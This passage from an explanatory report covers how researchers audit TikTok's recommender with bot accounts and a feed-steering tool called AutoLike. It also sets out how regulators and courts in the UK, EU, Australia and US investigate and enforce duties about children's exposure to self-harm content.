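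The team ran new accounts with rewritten software in January and February 2025. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, alongside a control account that behaved the same way except for the action under test. Watching had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier studies had found that following a creator did. The earlier studies had also found that watching more than 75% of a video had little further effect, but in the new test, playing a video four times produced a much stronger response.

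One result did agree with an earlier study. About 36% of recommendations matched the interests that the researchers had given the accounts, and the earlier study found a range of 30% to 50%.

The other differences may reflect changes to TikTok, but the researchers also found problems with their own measurements. The account data they requested from TikTok contained almost complete viewing histories but lacked most of the likes and follows. The bots had made these through TikTok's website, and some may never have reached the recommender. The conclusions also depended on the choice of measure. Watching seemed to have no consistent effect when the researchers compared the popularity of the recommended videos, but a clear effect when they compared hashtags.

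Even accounts that behaved identically received different feeds. On a scale where 100% means identical hashtags, the average similarity between two such accounts was about 10%, compared with 35% in one of the original studies. A difference between one 13-year-old's account and one adult's could therefore easily be due to chance. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts before the test ended and 15 afterwards. It banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team couldn't run the test there.

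These findings cast doubt on exact percentages and on claims about which action matters most, but they don't undermine the main finding of the mental health tests, that watching distressing videos leads the feed to show more of them. Amnesty found this in 2023 and 2025 with different methods, and Jamie and colleagues found it in their 2026 audit.

### Software that steers a feed

*AutoLike* automates the seeding. A researcher chooses a topic and a mood, and classifiers score each recommended video from 0 to 1 on both. The software can skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost the video, and then receives a reward based on the next one:

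> reward = 1 − (distance from the target / largest possible distance)

If the target is a very sad video about mental health, it scores 1 on each scale. A video that scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for sadness is 0.45 away from it. The largest possible distance is √2 (about 1.41), so the reward is about 0.68. Over many videos, the software learns which actions bring the highest rewards. A regulator could use the software to find out how little a user has to do before a feed starts recommending harmful content.

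The full learning method needs thousands of videos, and at 30 seconds each, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours. The researchers therefore used TikTok to test a simpler version that liked a video if its scores were high enough and skipped it otherwise. Once the software had liked at least four of the last ten videos, it skipped the next 50 so the researchers could see whether the recommendations continued.

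The account steered towards sad videos about mental health received twice as many of them as a control account by the end of the first phase, and three times as many by the end of the second. An account steered towards sadness in general received no more sad videos than the control. The researchers suggest that TikTok responds more to topic than to mood. But each experiment used one account and about 150 videos, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

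*AutoLike* isn't yet suitable for testing a self-harm filter. Its classifier recognised mental health videos fairly accurately in a manual check, with an F1 score of 0.82, but did poorly on videos collected from self-harm hashtags. The software uses the same classifier to choose which videos to like and to count the results. If the classifier mislabels breakup songs as mental health videos, the software will like them, TikTok will recommend more, and the test will wrongly show a growing number of mental health videos.

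### A test that could settle a claim of enforcement

To test a platform's claim that its feed doesn't recommend self-harm content to children, researchers could publish their definitions before collecting any data, taking the wording from the platform's own rule. They would need separate categories for content that the platform bans, content that it allows but promises not to recommend, and sad content that matters only in large amounts. They would also have to state in advance which result would count as a failure.

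The test would need at least three groups of randomly assigned child accounts. One group would first watch videos about self-harm, another would watch cooking videos in exactly the same way, and the third would watch no chosen videos beforehand. The third group shows what a new user receives. The cooking accounts show how strongly the feed responds to an ordinary interest, which Kaplan and colleagues measured at 89 videos out of 200. If the self-harm accounts received a similar share of videos on their subject, the filter would be having very little effect.

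Two coders with clinical training would then label the videos without knowing which account had received them, and a third would settle disagreements. Mixing the videos from all three groups would make it harder for the coders' expectations to bias the labels. The researchers should save the videos as well as the links, because platforms and users delete posts, which kept Amnesty from fully copying its original account's history.

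Many short runs are better than a few long ones. If *n* is the total number of videos, *m* the number from each account, and ρ the similarity of videos within the same feed, from 0 to 1, then

> effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between videos from the same account (ρ) is 0.1, 4,000 videos from 20 accounts carry as much information about the average feed as 190 independent videos, while 4,000 from 200 accounts carry as much as about 1,380. Some runs still have to be long enough for a feed to narrow, and researchers should repeat the test in different weeks. Using many accounts also makes it less likely that an experiment run by the platform distorts the result. If a platform withholds a safeguard from 10% of users, there is a 73% chance that three test accounts all receive it, while a group of 50 will probably include about five accounts without it.

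One confirmed violation is enough to show that an absolute rule has failed, but a test that finds none doesn't prove that the rule always holds. If none of 50 seeded accounts receives a banned video, the share of such accounts that would receive one in a test of the same length is probably below 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 accounts with no violations.

Measure E1 of the UK code is harder to test from outside because it depends on what information the platform had about a video. Researchers can supply some of that information by reporting a harmful video from one account and checking whether the feed still recommends it to other child accounts. If the feed still does so while the report is awaiting review, the platform has kept recommending the video after a warning. If moderators have already cleared the video, the dispute is about their judgement. One French mother told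 Amnesty that she had reported videos to TikTok for six months, and that in 90% of cases the company replied that the videos didn't break its rules.

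## What regulators and courts can check and enforce

A test account shows what a feed recommended, but not what the company knew about each video. Regulators and people who sue the company can demand its records. How they can use those records depends on what the law requires of the company.

### Ofcom's powers and its first cases

Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026) lists legally binding information requests, audits and interviews among the regulator's ways of getting evidence. Ofcom can also obtain a skilled person's report, in which an independent expert examines a specific compliance problem. Ofcom's staff could use a remote viewing notice to watch a platform's detectors, recommender and age checks operate in real time.

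If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers withdraw their services or block the site.

At first, Ofcom enforced the children's duties mainly against small, high-risk services such as suicide forums. It also requested more than 100 risk assessments and found "unacceptable issues" with many of them, according to Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). In March 2026 it wrote to six large services and told TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in particular to make children's feeds safer.

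Meta replied in May that it would extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube made no new commitments on feeds and maintained that theirs were already safe for children. Ofcom (2026) disagreed, citing its survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, in which 35% of those asked about one encounter with harmful content said it happened while they were scrolling their feed. The survey is good evidence that children encounter harmful content in feeds, but it is weak evidence about self-harm content in particular, because the most common kinds of harmful content reported were bullying and hate.

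On 16 July Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok's duty to prevent children from encountering primary priority content and its use of age checks (Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026)). Ofcom also told services that infer age from behaviour to switch to a method it lists as highly effective or prove that their own method is highly effective. In October it began investigating whether Meta had met its duties to assess risks from illegal content and risks to children (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)).

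The TikTok case was still open on 21 October, when EconoTimes' *Molly Rose Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death* (2026) reported that the Molly Rose Foundation wanted a separate investigation of TikTok's recommender. The request followed an inquest into the death of Adriana Retyte, aged 14. The coroner, Johanna Thompson, said that Retyte viewed suicide-related material on TikTok in her last week and that it may have affected her decision, though her reasons could not be established. It is also not established whether the feed recommended the material.

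Most of what Ofcom knows about a feed comes from the company that runs it, and companies have given it bad information before. In 2024, Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for inaccurate data about parental controls (*Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request*, 2023). In November 2026, it found that Meta had broken its obligations five times when answering information requests (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information*, 2026). Both cases fell under the Communications Act, not the Online Safety Act, but they are good reasons to use skilled persons' reports and remote viewing. In May, Ofcom was still considering whether to use either method on recommenders.

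The public sees much less than Ofcom does. In a reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom said that a platform must complete a children's risk assessment but needn't submit it unless Ofcom formally asks. Ofcom generally can't publish what it receives without the company's consent. It argues that confidentiality encourages companies to be candid, but confidentiality also prevents parents and researchers from comparing the risks a platform recorded with what its feed shows.

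### Whether following the code is enough

In March, Ofcom demanded more than its code requires. It described the "minimum necessary outcome" as children not being exposed to harmful content on their feeds. Measure E1 does not require that outcome, and a provider that follows the measure counts as having met the corresponding duty. A provider's feed could therefore fall short of Ofcom's demand without the provider breaking the law. Ofcom said that its May report did not assess whether the services complied with the Act.

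Companies have a reasonable interest in this protection, because a provider that followed the regulator's recommendations shouldn't be fined when its detector misses a new coded phrase. The objection is that this duty gives a company no legal reason to do more than the code recommends, even if it knows its feed still shows children self-harm content, and Ofcom and Parliament can take years to amend a measure.

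The protection covers only measures that a provider has actually taken, so Ofcom can still examine whether TikTok's running system acted on user reports and classifier scores. A provider that uses its own methods must ensure that they can meet the duty in the Act. A high rate of exposure is stronger evidence against such a provider, but still not conclusive, because the duty is to use proportionate systems.

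### Risk duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, serious risks that arise from their design, including their recommenders. Those risks include harm to children and to mental health. Article 35 then requires the platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks.

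The platform pays for a yearly independent audit, and the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Platforms publish the audit and the risk assessment with confidential parts removed, so Europeans can read the kinds of documents that usually stay private in the UK. But the Act doesn't require an auditor to publish how often a feed shows children harmful content. An auditor could confirm that a company assessed the risk of repeated sad videos and tested a limit on them, without publishing how many such videos teenagers received.

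The European Commission enforces the EU's Digital Services Act on the largest platforms, and Article 40 lets it make them explain how their recommenders work and how they test them. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators can also request internal data to study risks such as the recommendation of self-harm content. They could ask for a random sample of what teenage accounts were shown, which test accounts can't provide. But that same month, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had both made it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

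### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened its TikTok case in February 2024. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s addictive design breaches*, the case also covers minors who misstate their age, and the Commission closed the part about advertising after TikTok made binding commitments.

In preliminary findings in February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). The Commission had examined TikTok's risk reports and internal data, sent it requests for information and interviewed experts. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*).

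On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed the risk of a "rabbit hole effect" in its For You feed nor taken effective measures against it. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that when a user repeatedly watches or likes potentially triggering videos, the system treats this as interest and "recommends more of the same". TikTok disputes the findings.

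The case concerns repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image, most of which a platform may allow, and it doesn't depend on showing that any one video broke a rule. Measure E1 in the UK, by contrast, tests videos one at a time.

According to an AI-generated summary, AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026), the Commission found that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed didn't reduce repetition enough, and that time spent watching could outweigh a user's request not to see something. The "Not interested" button did well in tests by Kaplan and colleagues, where software pressed it every time. Both findings could be right if real users press the button once and then keep watching. The Commission reportedly wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences and less on viewing time, make its controls easier to find and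 test the algorithm regularly.

TikTok can now inspect the file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission has been investigating Meta since May 2024 over similar concerns about Facebook and Instagram.

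Enforcement has been slow. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts five preliminary findings against TikTok without far-reaching consequences and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The Act allows interim measures in urgent cases. The first fine under the Act went to X in December 2025 for misleading verification badges and transparency failures, not for what its feed recommended.

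### Australia's minimum age and planned duty of care

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can make platforms report on how they meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, and can publish what it learns. Its position paper *Recommender Systems* (May 2026) explains that one expectation deals specifically with recommenders. Reasonable steps to meet it include letting users opt in or out, and ranking by qualities such as authoritativeness or diversity. A court can penalise a platform for failing to report, but not for failing to meet the expectation.

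Australia also has binding industry codes that require platforms to give users tools for limiting access to certain material. Such a tool may involve designing the recommender not to promote that material. The position paper favours a layered approach and anticipates a legal duty of care, which the government has promised but Parliament hasn't yet enacted.

The country's best-known rule, which is simpler, has since December 2025 required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. Without an account, a child has no personal history for a feed to learn from over months. But the rule doesn't make feeds safer for 16-year-olds or for younger children whose false ages the platform accepts, and it doesn't stop children from watching videos without logging in. The UK government plans its own bar on under-16s from 2027 (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the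 UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*).

Tests by the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia provide some evidence for a broader duty. In *Not Just Algorithms*, researchers primed accounts for fictional 16-year-olds, who would be old enough to keep their accounts under the new law. None of TikTok's recommendations promoted eating disorders, but 23% of Instagram's and 67% of X's did. Another 13% of X's recommendations showed self-harm imagery.

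TikTok did much worse at screening advertisements and removing reported posts. It approved all 12 of Reset.Tech Australia's test advertisements for dangerous weight loss, which the researchers withdrew before they ran, and removed only 15.5% of 110 reported posts that promoted eating disorders. A law that covered only recommenders would not have covered either failure, so the group wants a duty of care that covers every system on a platform.

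### Why American plaintiffs argue about design

The United States has no regulator like Ofcom that oversees feeds, so much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, after the state argued that the company had misled the public about safety.

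The California case was about features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, not particular posts. Plaintiffs choose this approach mainly because of Section 230, a 1996 law under which courts can't treat a platform as the publisher of material that other people provide. A claim that TikTok is liable for showing someone another user's harmful video is therefore likely to fail, but a claim that the company built an unsafe product may survive. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

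A recommender is hard to classify legally because the company writes the software, but the software selects other people's videos. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Other courts treat selecting and arranging posts as an ordinary part of publishing, which Section 230 does protect.

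A court dismissed the Nasca family's lawsuit against TikTok under Section 230, and the family has appealed. The experiment that left Chase Nasca without a safeguard shows why it is hard to separate a platform's design from the content it hosts. TikTok chose to withhold the safeguard, which looks like a design decision, but the safeguard would only have changed which of other people's videos he saw.

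### The free-speech and causation defences

Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects their choice of what to recommend. This argument can weaken a Section 230 defence, because a platform that calls its feed its own speech will find it harder to claim that the feed contains only other people's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform is expressing itself when it curates a feed according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

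Under that distinction, a feed that recommends whatever people watch longest could have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than a policy against recommending self-harm content, which is the kind of content standard the Court had in mind. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to challenge the use of watch time or the lack of a limit on scrolling, rather than ask a court to decide which videos about depression a platform may recommend. The free-speech objection is strongest when a remedy would push platforms to hide lawful posts, such as recovery diaries.

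The other main defence is to dispute causation. Depression and self-harm have many causes, and someone who watches distressing videos may do so because they are already unwell. Platform records can show what a person saw and for how long, but not how that person would have felt with a different feed.

Under California law, a plaintiff has to show that the company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but not that the product was the only cause. The coroner's finding that online material contributed to Molly Russell's death is worded similarly, but an inquest doesn't decide civil liability. A verdict for one plaintiff doesn't prove that the same feature harmed another. Damages don't require a company to change its feed, but they make it more expensive to keep the existing design, especially with thousands of similar claims pending.

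### The two bills in Congress

Congress is considering a duty that wouldn't depend on an individual proving injury. The Kids Online Safety Act, sponsored by Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features so as to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors, including suicidal behaviour and eating disorders. A competing bill does not include a duty of care.

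The senators have used the TikTok experiment to argue for their bill. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, reports that when their subcommittee asked TikTok in 2021 for its research on teenage mental health, the company sent screenshots of its website and public reports by others. The senators conclude that voluntary promises aren't enough. Opponents of a duty of care worry that platforms would meet it by hiding anything controversial. The bill's focus on design features reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a recommender is a design feature.

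### Three duties applied to one feed

A law can require a platform to follow a process, reach an outcome or take reasonable care. The difference matters most when a platform follows the required process and its feed still shows harmful videos. In the earlier example of measure E1, one provider's filter withheld the 700 videos that the provider's information indicated were harmful, but another 300 harmful videos could still appear.

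| Duty | What an investigator has to establish | Result for this feed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a process | What the provider knew about each video, and what its system did | Complies |
| Reach an outcome | How often children were shown harmful videos | Depends on the legal limit |
| Take reasonable care | Which risks the provider could foresee, and which precautions it could have taken | Depends on why it missed the 300 |

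To check compliance with the process duty, an investigator needs the provider's logs. These should show that the filter withheld the 700 and that nothing had indicated a problem with the other 300. If children had reported 50 of those 300 and the provider had ignored the reports, it would have breached the duty.

An outcome duty needs a measurement of exposure and a definition of harm that both sides accept. Suppose the law allows ten harmful videos per million views by children, and reviewers find 40 in a random sample of one million views. The true rate is probably between 29 and 54 per million, so the feed breaches the limit, whatever the reason. If the limit were 50, the same sample couldn't show whether the feed complied. If it were zero, one confirmed harmful video would prove a breach, and every large feed would probably fail.

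Reasonable care depends on what the company knew and could have done. American lawyers sometimes express the idea with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand, which implies that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

> burden of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an engineer had shown six months earlier that a second detector would catch 200 of the 300 videos, and managers rejected it because watch time would fall by 0.1%. An email recording that decision would be strong evidence of negligence, even though the filter had followed its process. The burden of adding the detector includes any supportive videos it would have hidden, as well as the lost watch time. If the 300 videos used a phrase that first appeared that week, and the company was already retraining its detector, it may have taken reasonable care. A person suing for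 damages would also have to prove that the failure contributed to an injury, whereas a regulator enforcing a duty of care might not.

Existing laws span more than one row. Measure E1 is a process duty, but the section of the UK Act behind it requires systems designed to prevent exposure, so results are relevant evidence. The word "effective" in the EU law also makes results relevant. None of these laws sets a maximum rate at which a feed may show children self-harm content.

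Each duty also gives companies a way to protect themselves without protecting users. Under a process duty, a provider can avoid collecting information it would have to act on. Under an outcome duty, a provider benefits from defining harm narrowly, or from filtering so broadly that it hides recovery stories. A duty of care makes internal research risky, because a study that finds a problem can later be used to show a jury that the company knew about it. TikTok's review of Nasca's account is the kind of document lawyers might advise a company not to write. A regulator could make it harder for companies to avoid such evidence by requiring every large platform to measure what children are shown.
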